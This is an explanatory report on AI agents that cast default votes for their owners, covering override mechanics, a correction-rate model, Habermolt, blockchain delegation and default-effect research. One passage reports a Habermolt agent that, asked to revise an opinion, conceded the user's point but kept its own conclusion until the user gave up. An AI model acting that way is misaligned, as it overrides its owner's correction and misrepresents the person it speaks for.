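# Default effects and human override of votes cast by AI agents

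## How an AI agent votes by default and how a person can override it

An AI voting agent is a program that learns one person's preferences and takes part in votes on that person's behalf. Some agents only recommend a vote. Others cast a default vote, which counts unless the owner intervenes. A standing mandate is the owner's authorisation for the agent, which lasts until the owner withdraws it or it expires. Designers have proposed default votes for public decisions, shareholder meetings and organisations whose members govern them on a blockchain, a ledger shared by many computers.

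The case for such agents starts from low turnout. *Agent-Mediated Social Choice* (Grandi, 2018) cites an online vote in Madrid on renovating one of the city's main squares, in which 8% of eligible citizens took part. *Augmented Democracy*, Hidalgo's written companion to a TED talk, adds Chile's Senador Virtual, a site that asked the public about senate bills for more than a decade and drew a few thousand votes on each. Hidalgo concludes that people are short of time and attention, and that a better channel for voting would not help much. An agent can supply the attention they lack. Its designers rely on the owner's right to override the agent to keep the owner in charge, but that right is effective only if people use it when the agent gets their vote wrong.

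### From casting to count

A hypothetical association of 100 members, each with an agent, has to decide whether to sell a building. Ana is one of the members.

To vote for a person, an agent first needs information about her views. Hidalgo separates active data, such as her survey answers and her corrections of the agent's earlier mistakes, from passive data, which she produces for other reasons when she reads, buys and posts things. Grandi's imagined agents, called voting avatars, also read their owners' emails and train on a number of votes that the owners cast in person every month. Passive data is easy to collect but can mislead. In the short story at the centre of Grandi's paper, a citizen named Sylvia discovers that her avatar leaned against extra visas for refugees from the Mars colonies because she had looked at some dubious sources out of curiosity a couple of days earlier.

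When Hidalgo wrote his companion text, he thought existing software was far from good enough to predict how a person would vote. Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, later tested language models on 8,719 choices between pairs of policies, which 267 volunteers had made during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. They trained each model on half of the volunteers and had it predict the choices of the other half from their demographic profiles. The best model predicted 76.7% of the choices correctly and three others about 70%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

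Those models are old now. The test was also hard because the models knew a person's age, education and politics but none of her earlier choices, and easy because picking between two campaign promises is simpler than judging a bill. So we can learn little from the 23% error about an agent built today. But all six models that Gudiño and his co-authors compared did better on liberals than on conservatives and centrists, and better on people with a college education than on people without one. This unevenness may persist in newer agents. If it does, some groups will have many more misvotes to catch than others, where a misvote is a default vote that differs from the one the person would have cast after looking at the question herself.

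Next, the agent reads the proposal. In Hidalgo's scheme, an algorithm predicts the user's vote from her data and information about the bill. She picks the algorithm from an open marketplace and can swap it at any time. Grandi's avatar searches for opinions, consults influential avatars, and revises its position as it follows the debate through the day. This makes it harder for its owner to check, because the vote it casts in the evening may differ from the one she approved of that morning.

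Ana's agent now votes for the sale and sends her a notice. Sylvia's notice contains a short summary of reasons, links to authors she finds reliable, extracts from her emails with a friend, a list of her past decisions on related issues, and a warning light, which she ignores, that turns yellow when the vote clashes with positions she has defended before. *What role should artificial intelligence play in democratic processes?*, a plan on Geneva's participation site (participer.ge.ch), has the agent tell the citizen how and why to vote before the vote is cast. She can correct the decision and check afterwards that the right one went through. The order makes less difference than it seems to, because Ana has the same job to do either way as long as silence produces a vote.

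The notice normally opens Ana's override window, the period in which an override still counts. The window closes when the association counts the votes, or at an earlier cut-off. This example assumes 48 hours; neither Hidalgo nor Grandi proposes a figure. After the window closes, the association counts the votes as they stand, and the total doesn't show whether Ana checked her agent's vote and left it alone or never saw it.

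### Four ways to object

Ana can object in several ways, which affect the count differently. An override replaces the default vote with her own vote on the same question. An individual veto cancels her default vote and leaves an abstention. Withdrawing the standing mandate ends the agent's authority to vote for her. A collective veto lets a set number or share of voters block or reopen a decision.

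Suppose the agents have cast 51 votes for the sale and 49 against, and the sale needs more votes for than against. Ana's agent voted for it.

| What Ana does | What happens to her vote | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | It stands | 51–49, the sale passes |
| Overrides it | A vote against replaces it | 50–50, the sale fails |
| Vetoes it individually | It becomes an abstention | 50–49, the sale passes |
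| Withdraws the mandate, for future votes only | It stands, and her agent casts no more | 51–49, the sale passes |
| Joins a collective veto that needs ten members | It stands, and she is one objector of the ten | 51–49, the sale passes unless nine others join |

Only the override changes the outcome here, because it moves the margin by two votes and the individual veto moves it by one. If the sale instead needed the support of 51 of the 100 members, Ana's abstention would defeat it just as her vote against would. Hidalgo would send a bill back for rewriting if 30% voted in favour, 25% voted against and 45% abstained. Under a rule like his, enough individual vetoes would reopen a question that the agents had settled.

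Withdrawal is the option most likely to mislead the person who uses it. The table assumes that it applies only to future votes, but a designer could also let it cancel any vote whose window is still open, like an individual veto on each. Someone who withdraws her mandate in anger over the sale may well believe that she has stopped her vote for it, but that depends on a rule she has probably not read. Withdrawal also stops all of her agent's later votes, including those it would have got right, so from then on she votes in person or not at all.

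Members can join a collective veto even if their own agents correctly voted against the sale. But the veto protects Ana only if nine other people notice the decision and care about it within the same 48 hours.

### What the proposals leave to the owner

Designers have written a good deal about correcting an agent but much less about correcting a vote it has already cast.

In Hidalgo's scheme, users can tell their agent (he calls it a digital twin) that it predicted wrongly, change its algorithm, or withdraw their data at any moment. None of these overrides a vote, but the scheme doesn't need an override because the experiments he proposes are unofficial and non-binding. They would estimate how much support a bill would have had if the users had voted on it directly, and people could then compare that estimate with what their parliament did. He recognizes that a working system would need more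 rules, but leaves open how often it should ping its users and whether their stated preferences should expire.

The votes in Grandi's story are binding. A central authority authenticates each avatar to vote for its citizen, and on most days Sylvia ignores the agenda. When she notices the mistake about the visas, she and the avatar discuss it for five minutes, and the avatar learns from the conversation. Grandi does not say whether that vote was still open or whether she could have changed it. He insists that an avatar must be able to explain its behaviour in terms its owner understands. He lists an avatar's proper level of autonomy and the legal status of the decisions avatars help to make among the ethical questions still to settle.

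In a post of 21 February 2026, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed something similar for blockchain organisations and for democratic government more widely. His personal governance agent would infer its owner's votes from her writing, conversations and stated preferences. When unsure, it would stop and ask her, giving her the relevant context. He complains that existing forms of delegation leave a supporter with no influence after she presses one button. Under his plan, her main chance to intervene comes before the vote, when the agent chooses to ask her. This helps when the agent is unsure, but if it is confident and wrong, she still needs a way to override it. Lavi's *One Person, One Bot* (2025) likewise assigns every citizen an agent as a political delegate.

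The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* argues that in every version of the digital twin, from the augmented democracy of 2018 onwards, the person gets no further say over how the twin represents them. This is too strong for Hidalgo's plan, which lets users correct a twin and even replace its algorithm. The criticism fits better the start-ups that build twins of whole populations to predict their behaviour. It still has some force when twins vote, because a correction made after the count can only improve later votes.

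### Where agents vote or advise today

Software that advises voters is already established. Grandi suggests building on Vote Match in Britain and StemWijzer in the Netherlands, simple tools that help voters work out their positions. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* expects AI assistants that keep learning their owner's politics to give more in-depth advice on candidates, ballot initiatives and political donations. A person who ignores such advice and stays at home casts no vote, whereas a person who ignores a default vote still has it cast for her.

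Blockchain organisations have gone further towards default votes, partly because they already use a similar system. In liquid democracy, a member may vote directly or delegate the vote to someone she trusts. *Liquid Democracy* (Hall, 2025) reports its use in blockchain governance and shareholder decisions, along with low participation and a concentration of votes among a few people. An inherited vote is one that a delegate casts because its owner did not vote directly. An AI delegate would inherit votes in the same way, but each owner could have her own delegate.

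The Near Foundation, which oversees the Near Protocol blockchain, was still developing AI delegates in 2025, according to MEXC News' *Near Foundation is working on an AI ‘digital twin’ for governance votes*. It planned to start with something like a chatbot, then build delegates for large groups, and finally give each member their own. The foundation hoped that voting would become a mathematical problem that computers could solve almost instantly. A vote that fast would leave members no time to override their delegates unless someone added a delay.

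EconoTimes' *Ethereum Repository Adds Two Draft Proposals for AI Agent Standards* reports that in October 2026 Ethereum's public repository of standards accepted ERC-8436, a draft standard for group decisions by AI agents that is still open to discussion. A common procedure for such decisions does not settle whether any of the agents votes for a human owner, or what that owner may do about the vote.

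AI Frontiers mentions proposals for AI proxies that would vote shares on behalf of investment funds. A fund usually votes the shares it buys with its savers' money, so an AI proxy working for the fund would answer to the fund's managers. The managers could override the proxy's votes, but savers could do so only if the fund gave them that power.

The literature still treats voting by AI agents in public elections as a future possibility. Hidalgo's experiments are non-binding by design, and Grandi presents his avatars in a piece of science fiction. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026), a doctoral thesis from Toulouse, describes its results as building blocks for future systems. This is weaker evidence than a survey of electoral law would be, and it does not rule out a local trial somewhere. But it does mean that anyone asking how voters would treat a binding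 default vote has to reason from other settings.

### The five steps of an override

Suppose that Ana's agent has cast a misvote. Five things must happen before an override repairs it. She receives the notice. She looks at it. She sees that the vote is wrong. She decides to do something about it. And she finishes in time. Write p1 to p5 for the probability of each step, given that all the steps before it have happened. The correction rate c, the share of misvotes that their owners override in time, is the product:

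c = p1 × p2 × p3 × p4 × p5

With invented values of 0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, c is 0.0756, so owners correct about 7.6% of misvotes. Out of 1,000 misvotes, 600 owners receive the notice, 240 look, 120 see the mistake, 84 decide to act and about 76 finish before the window closes. The other 924 misvotes are counted. Because the five values are multiplied, c can be low even when none of them looks alarming alone. If each were 0.9, owners would still correct only 59% of misvotes.

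Because c is the product of the steps, it can never exceed the weakest one, and improving that step usually raises c the most. In the invented example, doubling the share of people who look, from 0.4 to 0.8, doubles c to 15%. Perfecting the interface for submitting the override raises the last step from 0.9 to 1, which increases c to only 8.4%.

The word "given" in the definition matters when the numbers come from different studies. A laboratory study that shows every participant a wrong vote measures how well people spot mistakes when they have to look. People who open a notice by choice may follow politics more closely or trust the agent less, and may spot more mistakes. The formula also assumes that people correct votes only after opening the notice. Ana might hear about the sale from a neighbour and go straight to the voting page, in which case the true correction rate is somewhat higher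 than the formula gives.

### Why few overrides can mean two opposite things

An operator can rarely observe c, because that would require knowing which votes were wrong. The operator can measure the override rate, which is the share of all default votes that their owners override. A low override rate does not necessarily mean that people are content with their agents.

Let e be the misvote rate, the share of default votes that are misvotes, and let f be the rate at which people override votes that were correct, because they misread the proposal, say, or pressed the wrong button. Then:

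override rate = e·c + (1 − e)·f

If f is zero and owners override 100 of 10,000 default votes, the operator can't tell from that 1% override rate how many votes the agents got wrong. The agents may have gotten 1% wrong, with the owners catching every error. Or they may have gotten 20% wrong, with the owners catching only one error in twenty and leaving 1,900 wrong votes in the count.

The override rate is even harder to interpret if f is above zero, because the misvote rate is then (override rate − f) / (c − f). With an override rate of 1% and the invented correction rate of 7.6%, the agents must be wrong about 13% of the time if people never override a correct vote. If people override one correct vote in 200, the estimate falls to about 7%. Mistaken overrides too rare for anyone to investigate can therefore roughly halve the agents' apparent error rate. If people override correct votes and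 misvotes equally often, the override rate is the same whatever e is, so it gives no information about the agents.

Changes in the override rate over time are also hard to interpret. The rate may rise because the agents have got worse, or because a clearer notice has led more owners to check the votes. An operator who wants a low rate can get one by sending worse notices.

All this assumes there is a fact about how the person would have voted if they had looked at the question, and without one "misvote" has no meaning. But on some questions, looking may itself create the preference. Sylvia, for example, found that the talk about visas helped her form a view.

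Where the standard does hold, an operator can estimate e only by having owners cast some votes before they see what their agents would do, then comparing those votes with the agents' choices. In Grandi's story, Sylvia votes directly several times a month to train her avatar. Those votes could also be used to check the avatar's predictions if it recorded each one before she voted and she voted before seeing its suggestion.

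## How often people override votes already cast for them

The closest evidence comes from Habermolt, a public website where AI agents join political and ethical debates on behalf of their owners. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), whose criticism of digital twins is discussed above, report in *HABERMOLT* how often the site's users corrected their agents. Each agent states an opinion in its owner's name and ranks the proposals before the group. Both count until the owner changes them, so they work much like default votes, although the agents don't vote on laws. Evidence on votes in the strict sense comes from human and institutional delegates, on blockchains and at shareholder meetings.

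### What Habermolt's users did

An agent on Habermolt first interviews its owner and writes what it learns into a text file that serves as its memory. The owner sets how often it looks for new debates. Each time, the agent goes through the open debates and joins those where it judges that it knows enough about the owner. It writes a short opinion, ranks the group's candidate statements from best to worst, and may add a statement of its own. The site combines the rankings with the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares the statements in pairs, and displays the winner as the group's current consensus. Owners may not know about the debates their agents join this way, but they can also send an agent into a particular debate, in which case it interviews them on the topic first.

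A ranking can change while both the owner and her agent are away. When another agent adds a statement, the site inserts it in the middle of every existing ranking. The statement stays in that default position, which neither the owner nor her agent chose, until her agent next looks.

She can edit an opinion, ask the agent to rewrite it, or withdraw it, and the site then recalculates the result. She can also edit the agent's memory, rankings and statements. Debates have no fixed end, so she can override her agent at any time unless the person who started the debate closes it. Every week the site emails her about one of her agent's recent actions, with a link to revise it. A language model picks the action by scoring each one for the risk that it misrepresents her, but it can only compare actions with the agent's memory. If the memory is wrong, an opinion that matches it will get a low risk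 score.

Of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on the site, only 8 (9%) had ever revised one. The override rate could be far lower, because it is a share of votes rather than of users. If each user's agent had made ten contributions and users revised 1% of them, about 10% of users would have revised at least one.

Low and colleagues also report that 82% of opinions stayed as first written. They treat this as showing the same thing, but it doesn't quite, because the other 18% changed. If the percentage covers all 2,404 opinions on the site, about 430 changed, which would be more than 50 for each of the eight users. More likely, the agents made many of the changes, since their instructions let them update their earlier opinions without asking. Some changes may also come from people who run their agents outside the site, whom the count of 91 leaves out. Low and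 colleagues do not break the 18% down, so the eight users are a better guide to what owners did.

A more detailed record covers 22 days, in which 13 users completed 48 actions on their agents' work, including asking for a rewrite, editing by hand and approving what the agent had written. Recording approvals lets an operator tell users who looked and were content from users who never looked, which the override rate alone doesn't show. But the record doesn't represent ordinary use. During this period the researchers sent users a one-off email asking them to review actions the researchers had picked out as risky, and about half of the users' complaints came after it.

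Those complaints provide some evidence about the last step of an override, finishing it in time. Users told their agents what was wrong in 12 exchanges. Nine ended with a revised opinion and three with the user giving up. So even people who had seen a mistake and decided to act failed a quarter of the time, although 12 cases are too few to trust that fraction. Asking an agent to correct itself can evidently fail in ways that pressing "no" on a ballot can't. In one failed exchange, the user objected that Soviet central planning had failed. The agent conceded the history in its rewrite but kept its conclusion in favour of world government, and the user gave up. Two of the nine successful revisions also needed substantial editing by hand.

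Some of the complaints were about degree. One user changed a description of AI from "essential" infrastructure to "supporting" infrastructure. Others wanted to add an exception to a rule, or a second option alongside the one their agent had backed, and one found the text too hard to understand. Errors of degree often wouldn't matter in a yes-or-no vote, because an agent that exaggerates its owner's enthusiasm still votes the way its owner would. Habermolt may therefore give people more reasons to step in than a ballot would, which makes it more surprising that so few did.

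### Whether the agents had made mistakes

Eight users in 91 would not be concerning if the agents had represented nearly everyone well. Low and colleagues have no count of the opinions that owners would have rejected, but they have an indirect sign that the agents missed something. They measured how similar the opinions within each debate were, using a score that is higher for texts closer in meaning. The mean similarity was 0.745 for opinions that agents wrote unprompted and 0.649 for opinions that followed an interview on the topic. In the most extreme debate, 36 of 54 unprompted opinions began with the same four words, although almost all of those agents had a substantial memory of their owners.

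More information about the owner did not help. Agents with longer memories produced opinions that were, if anything, slightly more like everyone else's (a correlation of +0.15). A single model's tendencies do not seem to be the cause either, because agents hosted outside the site, which presumably ran on a wider range of models, scored 0.747. Low and colleagues suspect that the opinions reflect the language model's leanings on a topic rather than the information the agent has about its owner.

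This is plausible but far from proven. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, while agents wrote 766 unprompted. People who complete an interview on a topic probably have more definite opinions about it than people who don't. Two opinions can also be similar because their owners agree. Given the scores, it is hard to believe that the agents captured everything that set their owners apart, but the scores don't show how many of the 83 users who never revised an opinion would have wanted to.

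Habermolt's users were also volunteers on a small site with 159 agents, and no decision depended on what they did. Owners lost nothing by leaving a mistake in place, so people might well take more care over binding votes. But people who try a new site for AI representatives are probably more curious about their agents than most citizens would be. Nobody knows which of these opposing biases is larger.

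When an owner corrects her agent's memory, only its future contributions improve. She must find and revise any older opinions based on the same mistake herself, which would become more work the more she uses the agent. If it has joined 40 debates, she may have to check all 40. With default votes, she might similarly notice only one of several votes that are wrong for the same reason while their override windows are still open.

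### A larger study without an override

In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested AI representatives with 746 people in the United States. Each person tried three ways of dividing a budget among four AI policy priorities. In one, they joined AI agents in a discussion. In another, an agent asked them three questions and then spoke for them in a discussion with other agents. In the third, a single AI system interviewed them and wrote the budget alone.

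The procedure had no step at which people could review or correct their agents, so it gives no override rate. Participants did generally agree that their agent had represented their opinions accurately and had said nothing they wouldn't have said. This supports the reassuring reading of a low override rate, that agents make few mistakes, but only for agents that have just interviewed their owners on the topic, which Habermolt's agents usually hadn't done. Participants were also judging a short discussion with nothing at stake.

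Participants still preferred to speak for themselves. On a ten-point scale, they rated their satisfaction with direct discussion at 7.6 on average and with their agents at 6.9. Their ratings of the agent's accuracy explained almost none of the difference. One participant felt they had "no agency in the discussion despite the short interview". So people may want to step in even when their agent has made no mistake. If they vote in place of their agent and vote the same way, they raise the override rate without correcting an error.

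Participants' preferred budgets also changed, by an average of 13.9 percentage points between the surveys before and after the agent's discussion. An agent that described its owner perfectly at the start could therefore be out of date by the end. The study can't separate the effects of the interview and the discussion from each other, or from ordinary inconsistency in how people fill in two surveys. Habermolt similarly can't distinguish owners who are correcting their agents from owners who have changed their minds. This distinction matters to an operator because only a correction is evidence that the agent got its owner wrong.

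### Inherited votes on Cosmos and Solana

Two blockchain systems already let people override a default vote cast for them, though a human or a company casts it rather than an AI agent. Both rely on validators, who run the computers that record transactions. Holders of the currency delegate coins, called their stake, to a validator and receive a share of the rewards it earns. The validator also votes with that stake on proposals to change the system, so holders who chose a validator for its fees and reliability have also chosen who votes for them by default.

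On Cosmos, a family of blockchains that share much of their software, a proposal stays open for a fixed voting period. If a validator votes yes, delegators who don't vote inherit that yes in proportion to their stake. A delegator who votes herself takes her stake out of the validator's total and adds it to the option she prefers. She can do this before or after the validator votes, as long as the period is still open. If the validator never votes, the stake of delegators who don't vote isn't counted for any option.

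Solana's system follows the same principle. The Solana Foundation's *For Stakers*, a guide for delegators, gives the example of a validator with 1,000 SOL, the blockchain's currency, of which 800 come from delegator A and 200 from delegator B. Only A casts her own vote. If the validator has already voted, the system immediately cuts the validator's vote to 200 and counts A's 800 as she voted. If the validator hasn't voted yet, A's vote counts at once, and the system records her 800 so that it can leave them out when the validator votes.

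Casting that vote takes some technical skill. A needs a stake account that was active when the system recorded everyone's holdings for the vote, the cryptographic key that controls the account, and the address of her validator's voting account. She also needs a cryptographic proof that her stake was in the record, which the software fetches for her. According to the guide, she must first download the software and build it on her own computer, then run it by typing commands. The guide doesn't mention any notice telling her that her validator has voted. A delegator who knows about her validator's vote and wants to override it may still give up because of the technical steps.

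The guide explains how to override a validator's vote but doesn't say how many people have done so. Such a count could use either the share of delegators who override or the share of stake they hold. In the guide's example, half of the delegators override their validator, but they hold 80% of the stake. The share of stake matters for the result, while the share of delegators is a better measure of whether ordinary holders use the right. If one large investment fund always voted for itself, the share of stake could be high even if thousands of small holders did nothing.

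Also, not every direct vote is a correction. Some delegators vote before their validator does, so they have no default vote to correct, and others vote the same way their validator did. Where votes are public, an analyst can account for both cases by comparing the time and content of each vote with the validator's. This would give the rate at which active delegators disagree with their validators, which Habermolt cannot provide.

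If 30% of the delegators who voted directly disagreed with their validators, we couldn't assume that 30% of the others did too, because disagreement is one reason people vote. The majority who didn't vote may include people who trust their validator's judgement, people who have no view, and people who picked a validator for its low fees and don't know that it votes with their coins.

### Cardano, where delegators can only switch

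On Cardano, another blockchain, holders of its currency, ADA, assign their voting power to a representative of their choice, independently of any validator. A holder can't override her representative on a single question. She can register as a representative and cast her own votes, which requires a deposit of 500 ADA (about $80 at July 2026 prices), or switch to another representative for no more than an ordinary transaction fee. A switch takes effect at the start of the next five-day period, and most proposals stay open for between three and six of those periods. A holder who acts quickly could therefore move her vote before the count, but her new representative would then vote for her on every other question too.

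In *Cardano's Voltaire Governance*, Talmon and Elem (2026) examined the blockchain's records from September 2024 to August 2025. Of the 220,784 delegators in those records, 208,160 (94.3%) never switched representatives. Talmon and Elem conclude that representatives keep their voting power through inertia, even when they have become inactive or no longer share their delegators' views.

The records are better evidence of inertia than of the rest of the conclusion. They show who switched, but not what delegators thought of the votes their representatives cast. A delegator who was satisfied for eleven months and one who never looked both count as people who stayed. Someone who first delegated in August 2025 had at most a few weeks to switch, but counts in the 94.3% just like someone who had all eleven months. The percentage also weights every delegator equally. Ten representatives hold almost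 half of the active voting power on Cardano, so the decisions of a few large holders could matter more than those of the other 200,000 and still barely change the figure.

Talmon and Elem also give a much lower number of delegators, 76,738, without explaining the difference. The 220,784 figure includes all delegators who took part at any time over eleven months, whereas the 76,738 figure comes from a governance dashboard on a single day in March 2026 and includes only delegations active then. Some of the other 144,000 delegators may have sold their ADA or withdrawn. Others may still have a representative who has stopped voting. Representatives become inactive after about 100 days without a vote, and the ADA delegated to them is no longer counted. In March 2026, only 551 of the 1,544 registered representatives were active. The two sources may also define a delegator differently.

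If many delegators did leave, the 94.3% figure may overstate loyalty or inertia. Talmon and Elem count people who kept their first choice "without ever switching", which could include people who gave up on the whole system. A misvote rate would miss the problem facing those who stayed with an inactive representative, because nobody is voting on their behalf.

People switch delegates and override votes in response to different complaints. Suppose Ana, from the association with the building to sell, had a human delegate who voted as she would on 19 questions out of 20. She would have good reason to override the twentieth vote but little reason to dismiss the delegate. If she could only dismiss the delegate, she would probably do nothing, and the vote she disagreed with would stand. Another member might dismiss her delegate after one bad vote and so never need to override the next ten. The share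 of Cardano delegators who would have overridden a vote if they could may therefore be higher or lower than the 5.7% who switched.

Replacing an AI agent's algorithm or withdrawing its standing mandate is closer to dismissal than overriding one of its votes is. An operator who offers both remedies should report them separately. Few withdrawals and many overrides would suggest that people find their agents useful but imperfect, while few of both could have many different explanations.

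Some people try to cast their own votes and fail without knowing it. In *The Hidden Shortcomings of (D)AOs*, Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues (2023) studied 21 organisations that govern themselves on the Ethereum blockchain and looked for votes that had no effect because the accounts casting them had no voting power. In the organisation that runs Ethereum's naming service, these made up almost 30% of votes on an average day. The researchers suspect that many of the voters did not realise they had to assign their voting power to themselves first. Some may have had another motive, such as qualifying for a future handout of tokens. But if the suspicion is right, an operator who counted only successful votes would have classed these people with those who did nothing, even though they had decided how to vote and tried to do so.

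### ExxonMobil's standing instruction

The American oil company ExxonMobil runs a programme that lets retail shareholders (individuals rather than investment funds) give a standing instruction to vote their shares as the board recommends. A shareholder who opts in can still override the instruction by voting her shares herself, and the company reminds her once a year that she is enrolled. By 1 March 2026 more than 100,000 holders had joined, together owning over 3% of the company's shares.

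Unlike an AI agent's vote, this default vote doesn't depend on predicting the voter's views. An enrolled shareholder already knows her shares will be voted as the board recommends, so she only has to decide whether she agrees. That should make a misvote easier to notice than on Habermolt, provided she reads the proposals. She is reminded each year that she is enrolled, but the reminder doesn't alert her to proposals she would care about at the next meeting.

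The enrolment figure alone isn't enough to calculate an override rate. ExxonMobil would also have to publish how many enrolled shareholders voted their own shares and how many of those voted against the board. Even then, a low rate would be hard to interpret. Shareholders who often oppose the board have little reason to join, so those who did may have few votes to correct. But the programme also suits people who don't want to read the papers, and they wouldn't notice a vote that went against their wishes.

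An average over all questions could hide the ones that matter. Suppose every enrolled shareholder's votes are cast with the board, and each shareholder agrees with the board on nineteen routine items, such as the choice of auditor, but disagrees on one contested proposal. If they all corrected that one vote, the correction rate would be 100% but the override rate only 5%. If nobody corrected it, the override rate would be zero. Operators should publish overrides for each question to distinguish these cases. A low rate on a contested proposal would at least be surprising enough to investigate.

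### Comparing the cases

| System | What a person can do | Effort | Notice | Reported use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habermolt | Revise or withdraw one contribution | Follow a link in an email | Weekly, about one action | 8 of 91 users ever revised an opinion |
| Solana | Vote her own stake on one proposal | Install software and supply a key | None in the official guide | No count in the official guide |
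| Cardano | Switch representative | Make one transaction | Reminders only an idea for research | 5.7% of delegators switched in eleven months |
| ExxonMobil | Vote her own shares | Cast an ordinary shareholder vote | Yearly, about enrolment | Over 100,000 holders enrolled |

The 5% and 10% figures measure different things, and neither is an override rate. One is the share of people who ever corrected an AI agent, and the other is the share of accounts that replaced a human representative. Both also grow over time, since people who haven't acted yet may still do so.

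Effort can't be the whole explanation for the low numbers, because revising an opinion on Habermolt and switching representatives on Cardano are both fairly easy, and few people did either. Low stakes might also explain them. Nothing depended on the outcome on Habermolt. Cardano's voters control a treasury worth about $235 million, but one small holder's vote will almost never change how the money is spent. The same is true of one citizen's vote among millions in a public election. Ana has a better reason to check her vote on the building, since it could be decisive among 100 members.

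Habermolt is the only one of these systems known to notify people of a particular action taken in their name. This makes its result both the most relevant to AI voting agents and the most discouraging. But the emails cover only one action a week, a small sample of what a busy agent does, and Low and colleagues don't report how many users opened them. We therefore can't tell where in the five steps of an override people stopped. They may not have looked, may have looked and seen nothing wrong, or may have seen a mistake and let it go.

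In all these systems, people have also chosen to take part in some way, though not always in the voting. Habermolt's users wanted to try an AI representative, ExxonMobil's shareholders accepted the board's advice in advance, and Solana's delegators wanted a return on their coins. Lavi's plan to give every citizen an agent would include people who had made no such choice. Those who distrust the agents might check them closely and override them often. Others would barely notice they had an agent, and their agents would know the least about them, with few answers or corrections to learn from. Misvotes could be common and overrides very rare among these citizens, and an operator could not find them from the average override rate alone.

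## Why people keep a default they are free to change

Economists and psychologists have studied defaults mainly in pensions, health care and shopping, and found that people often keep an arrangement they wouldn't have picked themselves. They offer three explanations: keeping the default takes less effort, people read it as a recommendation, and people treat it as a starting point from which change feels like a loss. Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, call these ease, endorsement and endowment. All three can affect one person at once, but they lead to different predictions about whether Ana will override her agent's vote to sell the building.

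### Effort, advice and loss

To override her agent's vote, Ana has to decide whether she wants the building sold and then find the override button. Deciding is usually harder. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) describes a model by Choukhmane in which changing a retirement contribution costs a worker the equivalent of $250. Filling in a form doesn't take $250 worth of time, so most of that sum presumably reflects the effort of deciding and the temptation to put it off. If effort is the main reason people keep defaults, a one-click override will help owners who already have an opinion but do little for the others. Overrides would then cluster on familiar questions, even if the agents made more mistakes on obscure ones.

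People may also take a default as advice from whoever set it. The weight they give it depends on who they think that is, and Jachimowicz and colleagues cite research in which defaults had less effect on people who distrusted the designers. An agent's vote is unusual advice because it supposedly follows from Ana's own opinions. She can easily disagree with the association's committee, but to disagree with her agent she has to conclude that it misunderstood her or that she has changed her mind. If owners treat the vote as advice, they will override it less often when the agent gives persuasive reasons, even if the vote is wrong, and more often once they have caught the agent in a mistake.

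The third explanation is loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. Someone who starts from the default gives more weight to what she would lose by leaving it than to what she would gain. Jachimowicz and colleagues mention an experiment in which simply labelling a policy "the status quo" made it more attractive. So Ana should find it harder to override her agent if she reads "your agent has voted for the sale" than if she reads "your agent plans to vote for the sale", although her task is the same in both cases.

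But a vote has two starting points, the vote already cast and the situation the proposal would change. The association owns the building now. If Ana's agent has voted to sell it, the cast vote pulls her towards selling and the present situation pulls her towards keeping it. If the agent has voted against the sale, both pull her towards keeping it. Loss aversion therefore predicts that owners will override votes for change more readily than votes against it. The effort of overriding would not produce this difference on its own.

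### Consent to organ donation

The best-known evidence comes from a 2003 study by the behavioural scientists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein, who asked 161 people online whether they would be organ donors. One group imagined moving to a state where nobody was a donor without registering. A second group imagined a state where everyone was a donor unless they objected. A third group had no default and had to choose. In the first group 42% agreed to donate, compared with 82% in the second and 79% in the third. Anyone could change the default with a click, so the physical effort of changing it can explain very little of the difference.

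The third group allows a rough estimate of how many people correct a default that doesn't suit them. Suppose that 79% of every group wanted to be donors. The non-donor default was then wrong for 79%, and 42% switched away from it, so about 53% of those it didn't suit corrected it. The donor default was wrong for 21%, and 18% switched away from it, so about 86% of those it didn't suit corrected it. Perhaps people who object to donation feel more strongly about it than people who approve.

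These percentages are uncertain. Each group had only about 54 people if the researchers divided them evenly, the choice about organ donation was hypothetical, and the calculation assumes that the default changed nobody's mind. But every participant had the question on the screen, like an owner who has already opened her agent's notice. If nearly half of the people with an unsuitable default still kept it, delivering every notice would leave many misvotes uncorrected.

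Johnson and Goldstein also compared European countries. In four countries where people had to register as donors, between 4% (Denmark) and 28% (the Netherlands) had done so. In countries where the law presumed consent, the share who had not objected ranged from 86% in Sweden to more than 99.9% in Austria. These figures measure legal consent, which people in the presumed-consent countries give by never filling in a form, but people often retell them as counts of donated organs. Collins, in *Does presuming you can take a person's organs save lives?*, quotes the behavioural economist Dan Ariely, who was describing a chart of legal consent when he told his readers that similar countries have "very different levels of organ donations".

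The difference in actual donations is much smaller. Johnson and Goldstein used data from 1991 to 2001 and controlled for religion, education and medical infrastructure. They estimated that presumed consent raised deceased donors from 14.1 to 16.4 per million people, or about 16%. Another team, whose data covered more of Eastern Europe, estimated a 56% increase. *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019), a review of the field evidence, treats presumed consent as one of many influences on donation and stresses investment in the infrastructure for procuring and transplanting organs.

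Registered consent does not always lead to donation, because families can object, doctors can hesitate and hospitals may lack a suitable recipient. No similar obstacle keeps a default vote from being counted. The large difference in registered consent is therefore a closer parallel to default votes than the small difference in transplants, even though transplants matter more for health policy.

### Retirement saving, early and late

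A 401(k) is an American workplace pension that employees pay into from their wages, often with a contribution from the employer. Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied what happened when a company began enrolling new employees in its 401(k) automatically, leaving them free to opt out. An earlier paper by Choi, Laibson and colleagues gives their main figures. Fifteen months after the change, participation was 48 percentage points higher among newly hired employees and 11 points higher across the whole company.

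The new employees also tended to keep the contribution rate and investment fund that the company had preselected, a combination few earlier hires had chosen for themselves. Madrian and Shea attribute this to inertia and to employees' belief that the company was giving them investment advice. The study supports both the effort account and the recommendation account but does not show how much each contributes.

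Most of the early gap in participation closes with time, because many workers who seem uninterested at first are just slow to enroll. NBER's *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* graphs participation among workers whose employer had not enrolled them automatically. About 25% were participating after one month, 55% after two and 80% by month 20.

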